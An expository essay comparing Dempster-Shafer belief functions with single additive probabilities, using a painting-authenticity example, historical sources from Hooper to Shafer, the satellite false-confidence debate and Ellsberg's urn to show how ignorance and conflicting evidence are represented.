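# Ignorance and Conflicting Evidence: What Belief Functions Can Separate and a Single Probability Cannot

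## Two ways of being undecided

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical theory of how evidence supports the possible answers to a question. Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster worked out its basic mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Engineers and computer scientists use it to combine reports from sources that may be unreliable. In philosophy, it competes with the Bayesian view that a rational person assigns a probability to every proposition and revises it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in.

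Belief functions are appealing partly because of how they treat ignorance. A person with no evidence on a question and a person with a great deal of evidence on both sides may give the same probability, one half. Belief functions can describe these two people differently. A small example is mostly enough to show whether ordinary probability really loses this distinction and whether belief functions always keep it.

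### One painting, three cases

A painting in a gallery is either genuine or forged. The theory's term for such a list of answers, exactly one of which is true, is a "frame of discernment", or frame for short.

In case A nobody has examined the painting. There is no expert report, no chemical test and no record of sale.

In case B two experts have examined the painting and they disagree: one declares it genuine, the other forged. Each expert's method has a 0.9 chance of being sound. A sound method always gives the right verdict, and an unsound one gives either verdict with equal chance, whatever the truth. Whether one method is sound is independent of whether the other is, and of whether the painting is genuine. Each expert is therefore right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the two disagree on about one painting in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095). Exactly one method is sound in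 18 of every 19 disagreements, and neither is sound in the remaining one. So in case B one expert very probably reached the right verdict by a sound method, but the onlooker cannot tell which expert it was.

In case C, the gallery owned both the original and a copy, which counts here as a forgery. Somebody tossed a fair coin to decide which to hang, and nobody has looked at the picture since.

"One half" is a natural answer in all three cases, but for different reasons. Case A is a state of *ignorance*, in which a person has little or no evidence that bears on the question. Nothing she has favours either answer, and any number other than one half would seem to favour one of them. Case B is one of *conflicting evidence*, in which she has substantial evidence, but it supports incompatible answers. Two equally good experts disagree, so her evidence for "genuine" is as strong as her evidence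 for "forged". Case C is one of *known chance*, in which she has good evidence that a random process with known odds settled the answer. She says one half because those are the odds.

The person in case C is well informed, although C is easy to confuse with A because no one has studied the canvas in either case. In a 1978 essay on the early history of probability, which Yager and Liu (2007) reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, Shafer remarked that knowing a chance means knowing a great deal, and that people rarely know that much and nothing else.

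### Probability as degree of belief

Shafer's essay distinguishes two meanings of "probability", chance and degree of belief. A chance is a feature of the world that can be observed in frequencies, as when a fair coin lands heads about half the time. A degree of belief measures how certain a person is. Case C involves both, and the known chance of one half seems to justify a degree of belief of one half. In cases A and B, no known random process determined who painted the painting, so the one half can only be a degree of belief.

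Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the same rules as chances. The most important rule here is *additivity*, which requires the probabilities of a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. Someone who gives 0.7 to "genuine" must therefore give 0.3 to "forged".

A *prior* is the probability a person gives to a proposition before considering the evidence in question. If 80 of the last 100 pictures sold under this painter's name turned out to be genuine, 0.8 would be a sensible prior for the next one. In Case A there is no such record, so people usually use a prior of 0.5.

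The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence supports a proposition. It is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true, divided by its probability if the proposition is false. An expert from case B calls a genuine painting genuine with probability 0.95 and a forged one genuine with probability 0.05, so a verdict of "genuine" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. A verdict of "forged" has a ratio of 1/19.

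*Bayes' rule* combines the prior with the evidence. After learning E, a person's new probability for H is P(H and E)/P(E). Suppose the prior for "genuine" is one half and the first expert says "genuine". The probability that the painting is genuine and the expert says so is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The probability that it is forged and the expert says "genuine" is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The total probability that the expert says "genuine" is therefore 0.5, and the new probability that the painting is genuine is 0.475/0.5 = 0.95. The calculation is quicker in odds, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. The first verdict changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, and the second multiplies them by 1/19, which returns them to 1 to 1. A person who starts case B with a prior of one half therefore ends with a probability of one half, the same as at the start of case A.

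Belief functions drop the requirement of additivity. In *Two Theories of Probability*, Shafer (1981) illustrates the appeal of this with a real example about his own house in Kansas. He wanted to know which part of the house was the oldest, and an elderly neighbour told him, hesitantly, that the house had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer had no evidence against the story but only limited trust in the neighbour's memory, so he gave the story a degree of belief of 0.2, gave its denial zero, and left the remaining 0.8 uncommitted. An additive probability of 0.2 for the story would have required a probability of 0.8 that it was false, despite the lack of evidence against it. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe raised the same objection to additive probability in medical diagnosis, where evidence partly in favour of a hypothesis need not be evidence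 partly against it.

Bayesians have a well-known reply based on betting. Suppose Shafer's two numbers were ticket prices. He would charge 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the quarry story is true, and nothing for a ticket that pays 1 if it is false. A buyer who takes both pays 0.2 and is certain to collect 1. A person whose numbers are additive avoids a sure loss of this kind. The argument is good if a degree of belief is a price at which its holder will bet on either side, but Shafer denies that it is. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, a memoir, Shafer (2016) explained that he measured evidence by comparing it to the testimony of a witness who is reliable with a known probability. Evidence of strength 0.2 is as good as the word of a witness who is reliable with probability 0.2, and when such a witness is unreliable, the testimony shows nothing either way. On that reading, the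 zero records a lack of support for the denial and is not an offer to bet. The drawback is that someone who has to bet needs a further rule for converting support into odds.

### From testimony to belief functions

Rules for weighing the testimony of unreliable witnesses are older than Bayes' rule. In 1699 the Royal Society of London published George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* anonymously. It gave one rule for a report passed along a chain of witnesses and another for witnesses who independently tell the same story. (Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, dated Hooper's work on combining testimony to the 1680s.) If each witness has a credibility of 0.9, a report passed through two of them has a credibility of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a report on which two independently agree has a credibility of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

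Shafer's 1978 essay points out that these rules make sense only if the numbers are one-sided. Under Hooper's rule, ten agreeing witnesses with a credibility of 0.1 each have a combined credibility of about 0.65. This is reasonable if the other 0.9 for each witness stands for having learned nothing, but would be absurd if it were the probability that the witness's story is false.

In *Ars Conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713, the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli distinguished mixed arguments, which support both answers to a question, from pure arguments, which support only one. His example is a murder in a crowd. Trustworthy bystanders say that the killer wore a black cloak, and Gracchus is one of four men who were wearing one. This argument is mixed because one case in four supports his guilt and three in four support his innocence. Gracchus then turns pale under questioning. If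 a guilty conscience caused the pallor, it proves his guilt. If something else caused it, it proves nothing, since a murderer may also turn pale for other reasons. This argument is pure because it gives some support to guilt and none to innocence.

He also considered strong pure arguments on opposite sides of a question, which is close to case B. He wrote that one side might have 2/3 of certainty and the other 3/4, and he accepted both numbers although they sum to more than 1. Johann Heinrich Lambert, a mathematician and philosopher, published a better rule in 1764. For the same pair, it gives 1/3 to the first side and 1/2 to the second, and leaves 1/6 uncommitted. Lambert's rule is a special case of the rule Dempster found two centuries later.

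Shafer is writing about his own predecessors here, and not everyone accepts the lineage he draws. In *The Force of Proof by Which any Argument Prevails*, Shay and Brazil (2018) describe a disagreement with Theodore Hailperin, who explained Bernoulli's arguments with ordinary expected values. They agree with Shafer's non-additive reading but find his technical analysis informal.

Additivity came from gambling. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1718), Abraham De Moivre reasoned that an event with three chances to happen and two to fail has probability 3/5 of happening and 2/5 of failing, and that the two probabilities for any event always sum to 1. Shafer found no earlier statement of this rule for probabilities. De Moivre was counting equally easy cases in games, where the odds are known, as in case C. His successors, except Lambert, assumed the rule held for all numerical probabilities, including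 those based on testimony or on almost no evidence. By the nineteenth century, the standard treatment of agreeing witnesses was the Bayesian one developed by Laplace and his contemporaries. Its simplest form began by giving the witnesses' story a prior probability of one half.

The non-additive idea returned through a dispute in statistics. R. A. Fisher had argued that data can sometimes yield probabilities for an unknown quantity without a prior. Most statisticians were unconvinced, and Dempster looked for a version of the argument that would hold up. In a series of articles in the late 1960s, he replaced the single probability with a pair. The *lower probability* of a proposition is the amount of probability that must go to it, and the *upper probability* is the most that can go to it. He also gave a rule for combining pairs that come from independent observations.

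Shafer began to study these articles closely in the summer of 1971, as a graduate student who had taken Dempster's course at Harvard. According to Shafer's memoir, he found the rules of the probability calculus convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He decided to "surrender the word probability to the objective concept" and build a separate theory around the word "belief". Dempster's lower probabilities became degrees of belief. A person considering several possible answers could commit some portions of belief to single answers and leave others on groups of answers. The theory calls this division a mass function. It kept the mathematics of probability, and in their joint foreword to the collection by Yager and Liu, Dempster and Shafer wrote that the theory is best seen as a way of using probability.

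Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) grew out of a paper about a technical conjecture on weights of evidence. Few readers paid attention to the conjecture. By Shafer's account, they were interested in the introductory material, including the representation of ignorance by zero belief on both sides of a question. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the theory at a 1981 conference in Vancouver, where one of them, Jeff Barnett, named it "Dempster-Shafer".

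### The claim

Zero belief on both sides fits case A but not case B, where an expert supports each side. An additive probability cannot assign zero to both sides, because a zero for "genuine" forces a 1 for "forged". Probability theory still has a means of telling the cases apart, since a Bayesian can also hold probabilities for other propositions, such as that the first expert's method is sound, and these may well differ between A and B.

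The narrower claim to be tested is that one number for one proposition cannot separate case A from case B. Suppose we record a person's opinion on whether the painting is genuine as a single number, and additivity fixes the number for "forged". If the person answers one half in both cases, the two records are identical, and nobody can tell from the record alone which case it came from.

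## Why a single probability cannot show the difference

Because of additivity, a person in case A cannot give both answers a probability of zero to show that she has no evidence about the painting. She cannot give both a small probability either, because if "genuine" gets 0.1, "forged" gets 0.9, which would be reasonable only with strong evidence of a forgery. The only pair that favours neither answer is 0.5 and 0.5, which is also the pair in cases B and C.

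In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer described the difficulty as a failure to distinguish lack of belief from disbelief. Someone who lacks belief in "genuine" has no evidence for it, while someone who disbelieves it has evidence against it. A low probability for "genuine" could come from either person. Belief functions can distinguish them because the degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation can sum to any value up to 1. Both people give "genuine" a low degree of belief, but only the one who disbelieves it has to give "forged" a high one.

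Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, treats additivity as a consequence of a deeper requirement that a probability model assign every portion of belief to one fully specific answer. Suppose a detective's only evidence is that the culprit is twice as likely to be a man as a woman. A belief function can assign 2/3 to the group of male suspects and 1/3 to the group of female suspects and stop there. A probability function must also divide the 2/3 among the individual men, although the detective has no evidence for any particular division.

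### Life around Sirius

The traditional way to divide belief without evidence is to give every answer an equal share, which philosophers call the *principle of indifference*. Shafer tested it on whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius, a question about which most people know nothing. If someone lists two possibilities, life and no life, each gets 1/2. But she could just as well list three: life, planets without life, and no planets. Each then gets 1/3, so the probability of life falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the probability of no life rises to 2/3, even though she has learned nothing about Sirius.

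Splitting the other answer into cases shifts the probability in the opposite direction. In *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, Dubois considers life beyond Earth and lists animal life, plant life only, and no life. Giving each an equal share now makes the probability of life 2/3. Likewise, splitting "forged" into copies of real works and new inventions in the painter's style lowers the probability of "genuine" from 1/2 to 1/3 with equal shares. A person who uses belief functions can assign zero belief to both "life" and "no life", however she lists the possibilities.

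Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, doubts that a sufficiently ignorant person could know which list of possibilities is the right one for assigning equal shares. He uses an old puzzle to show that sometimes nothing favours one description over another. A glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and we know only that there is at most twice as much of one as of the other. The ratio of water to wine therefore lies between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over the values of this ratio gives 2/3 to "more water than wine", since the stretch from 1 to 2 is two thirds of the range. The ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over its values gives 2/3 to "more wine than water". The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first, so there is no reason to prefer one.

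A Bayesian can avoid this puzzle by using an uneven distribution. If the probability density is proportional to 1/x, where x is the ratio, "more water" and "more wine" each get probability 1/2 whichever way the ratio is written. Norton replies that greater ignorance brings more symmetries, and that no distribution can satisfy them all. Take an unknown quantity x between 0 and 1. Someone who knows nothing else should treat x and 1 − x alike, so the probability below 0.5 must equal the probability above 0.5. Other ways of relabeling the range also undo themselves when applied twice, such as replacing x by 1 − √(2x − x²). This turns 0.5 into about 0.134 and reverses the order of the values, so the probability below 0.5 must also equal the probability above 0.134. Both conditions can hold only if there is no probability between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points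 rules out probability everywhere else, so the total cannot be 1.

### Complete ignorance and negation

One may doubt that anyone's ignorance extends to such an odd relabelling, but Norton also has a simpler argument that uses only negation. Suppose someone is waiting for a coded message about two claims, "land" and "sea", and either, both or neither may be true. In one code book the number 6 stands for "sea", and in another it stands for "not sea". If she is completely ignorant about both claims, she should have the same degree of belief in message 6 whichever book is in use. She should therefore give every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible the same degree of belief as its negation.

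Additivity makes that common degree 1/2. But four combinations are possible (both, land only, sea only, neither), and each is itself an uncertain proposition with a negation, so each should also have a probability of 1/2. The four probabilities would then total 2, but they must total 1 because exactly one combination is true. With three answers the total would be 3/2. Dubois points out that only a frame with two answers allows every uncertain proposition to have a probability of 1/2. "Genuine or forged" is such a frame, which helps explain why 1/2 seems so natural for the painting.

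Norton concludes that complete ignorance is a definite state of belief but not a probability distribution. In this state, every uncertain proposition has the same degree of belief, even when one implies another. He notes that zero can represent ignorance in Dempster-Shafer theory. A probability of zero cannot, because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to one. Bayes' rule also can never raise a probability of zero, so a person who started there could never learn.

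How much this matters depends on whether anyone is ever completely ignorant. A visitor in case A knows something about galleries, painters and forgers, and Norton accepts that a prior can express *partial* ignorance when a person knows enough to choose a list of possibilities. A Bayesian can therefore say that Norton has described a state that no real person is in. Subjective Bayesians can also reply that they do not require equal shares, so they can give life around Sirius any probability they like and keep it when the list changes.

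### Popper's coin

In 1958, the philosopher Karl Popper raised a problem that this defence does not remove. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) reprints the argument. Popper considered the probability that a certain penny will land heads on some future toss. With no evidence about the penny, one may say 1/2. If a report then shows that a million tosses gave 500,000 heads, give or take 20, the probability is still 1/2. Popper called this the "paradox of ideal evidence", because the evidence leaves the supposed degree of rational belief unchanged. His untested penny corresponds to case A and his tested penny to case C.

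Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, separates two problems here. One is about relevance. On a definition that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, evidence is relevant to a proposition if it changes the proposition's probability, and by that test a million tosses are irrelevant to the next one. The other is about representation, since the same 0.5 describes a person who knows almost nothing about the penny and a person who knows a great deal. (Keynes himself treated the amount of relevant evidence as a second quantity, separate from probability.)

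Peden also observes that Popper's example works even if a theory merely permits 0.5 and does not require it. The example also works with numbers other than 0.5. Suppose a subjectivist gives "genuine" a prior of 0.3 because that feels right to her. The two experts of case B then give their verdicts. Her odds rise from 3 to 7 to 57 to 7 after the verdict of "genuine" and return to 3 to 7 after the verdict of "forged", so her probability goes from 0.3 to 0.89 and back. If she had instead learned that the gallery chose the picture by lot from ten, of which three were genuine, her probability would also have stayed at 0.3. Whatever number she starts with, some possible evidence would support exactly that number, and no one could tell from the number alone whether she had received it.

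Leonard Jimmie Savage, a leading Bayesian statistician, wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. He agreed that he might give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin he knew little about and for a well-tested one. But he would give two heads in a row a probability of 1/4 only for the well-tested coin. If someone considers every possible bias of an untested coin equally likely, for example, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/3, because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. Popper's reply did not address this point, and in 1959 he reprinted his argument essentially unchanged. Stigler thinks that Popper was attacking a position real Bayesians don't hold, since they reason with a whole distribution over the coin's possible biases, not only its average.

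Savage's reply shows that *probability theory* can distinguish the two coins. It does not affect Popper's observation about the single toss, which Savage did not dispute. Savage had to add a proposition about two tosses to express the difference.

### When poor data look like safety

A single probability can mislead as well as hide how good the evidence is. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how operators decide whether two satellites are about to collide. In its simplified model, the satellites collide if the distance between them at closest approach is smaller than their combined radius. Tracking data are noisy, so the operator has a bell-shaped probability distribution for the position of one satellite relative to the other. The collision probability is the share of that distribution inside the small zone where the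 satellites would collide.

Noisier data spread the distribution over a wider area. At first this can raise the collision probability, because more of the distribution reaches the zone. With even noisier data, the distribution becomes so thin that less of it falls in the zone, and the probability drops. Aerospace researchers call this *probability dilution*. Suppose the best estimate is that the satellites will miss each other by five times their combined radius. Under the formula Balch and colleagues use, the collision probability is about 0.2% when the tracking uncertainty (the standard deviation in each direction) is 1.6 times the combined radius, about 1.5% at 3.5 times, and about 0.12% at 20 times. Two operators with very different tracking data could therefore report almost the same low probability.

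If the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the operator will always compute a probability of at least 99.5% that they are safe, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. Balch and colleagues describe ratios above ten as typical, because operators usually know positions only to within hundreds of metres and satellites are metres across. They blame additivity, which requires the probabilities of collision and safety to sum to one. Poor data justify having little belief in a collision, but additivity then requires a strong belief in safety that the data do not justify.

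Lowering the alarm threshold is only a partial remedy. A NASA group treated any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this rule would flag two satellites on course for a head-on collision. The rate was 91.2% when the uncertainty was 10 times the satellites' combined radius, and 64.8% when it was 20 times. Above about 33.7 times, the rate was zero. With a combined radius of five metres, the rule could not raise an alarm until the uncertainty fell below about 170 metres.

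Their *false confidence theorem* generalises the point. It covers inferences about a continuous quantity, such as a position, when the probability density has no infinite peaks. For any level of belief below 1, say 0.99, and any frequency below 1, say 95%, the method will give some false proposition a probability of at least 0.99 in at least 95% of repetitions of the measurement. The proof uses a region around the true value, small enough that the method gives it a probability above 0.01 in at most 5% of repetitions. The proposition that the value lies outside this region is false, but by additivity it gets a probability of at least 0.99 in at least 95% of repetitions.

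Martin (2024), a coauthor of the theorem, conceded in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that the existence of such propositions is in a sense obvious, which is partly why statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. But he argued that the problem also affects ordinary propositions. Suppose a point in a plane is at distance 1 from the origin, and an instrument measures its position with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A Bayesian who starts with a *flat prior*, which treats all positions alike, will give the false statement "the distance is more than 1" a probability above 0.6 whatever the instrument shows. "The satellites will miss each other" is also a statement that a distance exceeds some value.

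A commenter on the essay *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* gave a Bayesian argument that someone who knows nothing about a pair of satellites should think a collision unlikely, because collisions are rare for any given pair. The commenter compared the theorem's proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle.

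The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. The detection rates of 91.2% and 64.8% measure how often noisy data would reveal a collision course if two satellites were on one. An operator already has the data and wants to know how often such data come with a collision. If the prior matches the real frequency of close encounters, about one in 200 encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.5% will end in a collision, so the number is not misleading. Martin's side agrees on this point. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), false confidence does not arise if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

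However, the satellite calculation uses a flat prior for convenience, rather than a prior based on records of past encounters. Some Bayesians are wary of flat priors. Gelman (2015) complained that the probabilities they produce tend to be too strong, and Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, listed among the problems the "terrible inferences" that result from flat or weak priors. If the prior is at fault, the remedy is to choose a better one, which doesn't require giving up additivity.

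A frequentist reply also casts doubt on the idea that additivity is to blame. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated satellites that were barely on a collision course. The Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the data got noisier. They also built a *confidence distribution* by calculating, for each possible true distance, how often noise would produce a measured distance at least as large as the one observed. It gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of the simulations, even though a confidence distribution is additive too. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) attributes this result to a lump of probability at a single value, which the assumptions of the false confidence theorem rule out. Additivity may make false confidence possible, but in the satellite case the problem also depends on how one converts a distribution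 for position into a probability for distance.

Practitioners have known about dilution for years. Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* that the collision probability can give a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain, but they recommend treating such probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move a satellite. Cunen and colleagues explain that experienced analysts treat a high collision probability as a warning but don't see a low one as a guarantee of safety.

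To find out whether a reported collision probability of 0.12% reflects good or bad tracking, an analyst can look at the spread of the distribution for the satellites' relative position. That spread is part of the same probability model, and is hidden only when the analyst reduces the distribution to a single collision probability.

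## How a belief function records evidence

A belief function assigns two numbers to each proposition. One measures how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, and the other how far the evidence leaves it possible. Both are calculated from a single division of belief. The painting example is small enough to work through by hand.

The frame is the list {genuine, forged}. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, points out that a frame depends on what a person knows at the time, so she can refine it later, for instance by splitting "forged" into several kinds of forgery. Each proposition corresponds to a set of answers. "The painting is genuine" corresponds to {genuine}, and "The painting is genuine or forged" corresponds to the whole frame. The frame is certain to contain the truth, so she learns nothing from the second proposition.

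A *mass function*, m, divides one unit of belief among the sets of answers. Each share goes to the most specific set that the evidence supports. No share is negative, the shares sum to 1, and in Shafer's version the empty set gets nothing, because one of the answers must be true. Two further quantities follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that share at least one answer with A

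Bel(A), the *belief* in A, is the total mass on sets that imply A. Pl(A), the *plausibility* of A, is the total mass on sets compatible with A. Any set incompatible with A implies not-A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A).

### One expert's verdict

Suppose the gallery has heard only from the first expert in case B, who calls the painting genuine. There is a 0.9 chance that the expert's method is sound, in which case the painting is genuine. There is a 0.1 chance that the method is unsound, in which case the verdict is worthless and the painting may be either genuine or forged. The mass function therefore puts 0.9 on {genuine}, 0.1 on {genuine, forged} and nothing on {forged}. Adding up the masses gives:

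- Bel(genuine) = 0.9
- Pl(genuine) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1
- Bel(forged) = 0
- Pl(forged) = 0.1

The 0.1 does not go to "forged", though anyone used to ordinary probability may expect it to. It is the chance that the method is unsound, and an unsound method is equally likely to give the verdict "genuine" whether the painting is genuine or forged, so its failure is no evidence of forgery. If unsound methods always gave the wrong verdict, a verdict of "genuine" from one would prove that the painting was forged, and the 0.1 would go to "forged".

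The Bayesian calculation for the same verdict, with a prior of one half, gave "genuine" a probability of 0.95, which is 0.05 more than the belief of 0.9. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, explains this kind of difference with a murder case. A witness whose reliability is 0.7 testifies that the killer is a man. With a prior of one half, the probability that the killer is a man is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, but the belief is only 0.7. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified part of the probability and the remaining 0.15 the random part, which would be relevant only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male. For the painting, the justified part is 0.9 and the random part is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

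The belief function assumes that the 0.9 chance that the method is sound, judged before the expert speaks, still holds afterwards. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.8 for "genuine" would revise it. Sound methods would say "genuine" 80% of the time and unsound ones only 50%, so the verdict would raise the probability of a sound method from 0.9 to about 0.94 (0.72/0.77). Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, accepts that testimony can bear on the reliability of its source. If a witness says something we know to be false, she must be unreliable, and her word then supports nothing. But a person who knows nothing else about the painting has no such grounds for revising the 0.9.

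### No evidence and a known chance

In case A there is no evidence to support anything more specific than the whole frame, so all the mass stays there. This is the *vacuous belief function*. In case C the fair coin puts 0.5 on each answer and leaves nothing on the frame. For a single answer, belief is the same as mass, so a short table can show everything:

| Evidence | Bel(genuine) | Bel(forged) | Mass on the frame | Pl(genuine) | Pl(forged) |
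|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case C: fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One expert says "genuine" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Cases A and C both have a probability of one half, but they differ in their uncommitted mass. If the visitor in case A hears about the coin toss, her whole unit of belief moves from the frame to the two answers, while a Bayesian who started at one half stays there, as with Popper's penny.

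Smets argues that ignorance should give both answers a belief of zero, even though any equal pair of numbers would treat them alike. In the example, three slips of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition that you have not read, and you know only that exactly one is true. By symmetry, you should believe each to the same degree, α. You also have no reason to favour C over "A or B", so "A or B" should get α too. But the mass that supports A and the mass that supports B both support "A or B", so its belief must be at least 2α. Since α is at least 2α and cannot be negative, it must be zero. No probability function can meet these conditions, because additivity would make α equal to 1/3 and the probability of "A or B" equal to 2/3.

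Case C also shows that an ordinary probability function is a belief function with all its mass on single answers. Each single answer is either in A or incompatible with it, so belief and plausibility are equal. Since Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A), the beliefs in A and not-A then sum to 1. All the mass may instead be on one larger set, as when a detective is certain that one of two suspects is guilty and knows nothing more.

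Smith argues that the larger number of sets need not make belief functions impractical, because most sets usually get no mass. Six possible answers give 63 non-empty sets, but a fair die needs only six shares of 1/6, as in probability theory, and total ignorance needs only one share.

### A recording and a biased coin

Smith uses another detective story to distinguish weak evidence for a proposition from good evidence that its chance is low. A detective has hidden microphones in ten places, and a programming error has mixed up their signals. She hears a woman's voice, but there is only a 10% chance that it came from the scene of the crime. If it did, a woman is guilty, but otherwise she has learned nothing about the culprit. She therefore puts 0.1 on the set of female suspects and 0.9 on the whole frame.

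In a second version of the story, there are no microphones. The detective learns that a crime syndicate tossed a biased coin to decide who would do the job, with a 10% chance of choosing a woman and a 90% chance of choosing a man. She puts 0.1 on the female suspects and 0.9 on the male ones.

Her belief that a woman did it is 0.1 in both versions. Her belief that a man did it is zero after the recording and 0.9 after the news about the coin. The plausibility that a woman did it is 1 after the recording and 0.1 after the news about the coin. The poor recording gives her little reason to suspect a woman and no reason to rule one out.

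According to Smith, the recording raises the detective's belief that a woman did it without changing her belief that a man did. Bel does stay at zero for "a man did it", but the plausibility of a male culprit falls from 1 to 0.9. The recording counts against the men in the sense that there is a 10% chance it clears them. A belief function separates this from support for the women, whereas a probability function has to express both in one number.

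A single probability can distinguish these two versions if the detective has a prior. If she starts from one half, her probability that the culprit is female is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 after the recording and 0.1 after learning about the coin. But 0.45 of the 0.55 comes from her prior, and she would also reach 0.55 if the syndicate's coin had a 55% chance of choosing a woman. The belief functions would still differ in that case, with a mass of 0.9 on the frame after the recording and none after learning about the coin.

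### Ellsberg's urn

Most real ignorance is partial, as in an example the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball at random. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, but there is no evidence about how to divide the 2/3 between the two colours.

Smith's mass function puts 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Red's belief and plausibility are both 1/3, the same as its probability. Black and yellow each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3. Black's plausibility is 2/3 because at most 60 of the 90 balls are black. "Red or black" has a belief of 1/3, because {red} is the only one of the two sets that implies it, and a plausibility of 1.

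Dividing the 2/3 equally between black and yellow would give each colour a probability of 1/3, the same as for an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. The belief functions for the two urns differ, because the known urn has a mass of 1/3 on each single colour and none on {black, yellow}. If Ellsberg's urn were known to hold 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones, the masses would be 1/3 on red, 4/9 on black and 2/9 on yellow. The mass function for Ellsberg's urn shows that the ignorance is confined to {black, yellow}.

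Mass functions cannot capture every kind of partial knowledge, though. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, considers two events that each have a probability of one half, when nothing is known about how they are connected. Suppose the gallery tossed fair coins to choose between original and copy for two paintings, but we don't know whether it tossed separately for each painting or used a single toss for both. A single toss could have been used either to hang two originals or two copies, or to decide which painting would be the original and which the copy. Any one of the four combinations of genuine and forged may therefore have had a probability of zero, so each should have a belief of zero and no mass of its own. Yet "the first is genuine", "the first is forged", "the second is genuine" and "the second is forged" should each have a belief of one half. Each of these propositions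 covers two combinations, and since the single combinations have no mass, the pair itself must have a mass of one half. The four pairs would need a total mass of 2, but masses must sum to 1.

### What the numbers mean

So far, a mass of 0.9 has meant a share of belief backed by evidence, but the theory's main contributors explain that phrase differently. Smets complained that the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" covers several models that share the same mathematics but have different ideas of uncertainty, and that they differ mainly in how they handle new evidence.

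Dempster's construction starts with an ordinary probability distribution for one question and a mapping that links each of its outcomes to a set of answers to another question. For the expert, the outcomes are "sound", with probability 0.9, and "unsound", with probability 0.1. The mapping links "sound" to {genuine} and "unsound" to {genuine, forged}. The mass on a set is the probability of the outcomes linked to exactly that set, and Bel(A) is the probability of all outcomes linked to sets contained in A. The 0.9 is thus an ordinary probability about the expert's method. According to Denœux, a Bayesian compares her evidence to a situation in which chance determines the truth, as the coin does in case C, whereas a user of belief functions compares it to one in which chance determines what the evidence means.

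Dempster originally called the two numbers lower and upper probability. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) denied that the theory contains an unknown true probability, which for the painting being genuine would lie between 0.9 and 1, and regretted the confusion caused by names that suggest one. He preferred to give three numbers that sum to 1: the probability for a proposition, the probability against it and the probability of "don't know". For "genuine", these are 0.9, 0 and 0.1 after the expert's verdict; 0, 0 and 1 in case A; and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in case C.

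Shafer's standard example of an unreliable witness is a friend called Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he gives her story a belief of 0.9. The 90% measures how often such witnesses have been reliable, whatever they reported, so it gives no information about how often trees fall on cars. For this reason Shafer also rejects the idea that belief functions are bounds on an unknown probability. Probability functions that lie above a given belief function always exist, but in a case like Betty's they don't correspond to any frequency, and he sees no reason to treat them as beliefs.

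For evidence with more than two possible meanings, Shafer replaces the witness with a message in a randomly chosen code. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) retells a simple version by K. B. Laskey. A spy reports on whether the enemy will attack at dawn, using one of two codes, chosen with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Her message is "banana", which means that she could not find out in the first code and that there will be no attack in the second. The recipient doesn't know which code she used, so he puts 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame. With more codes, the same story can produce any mass function.

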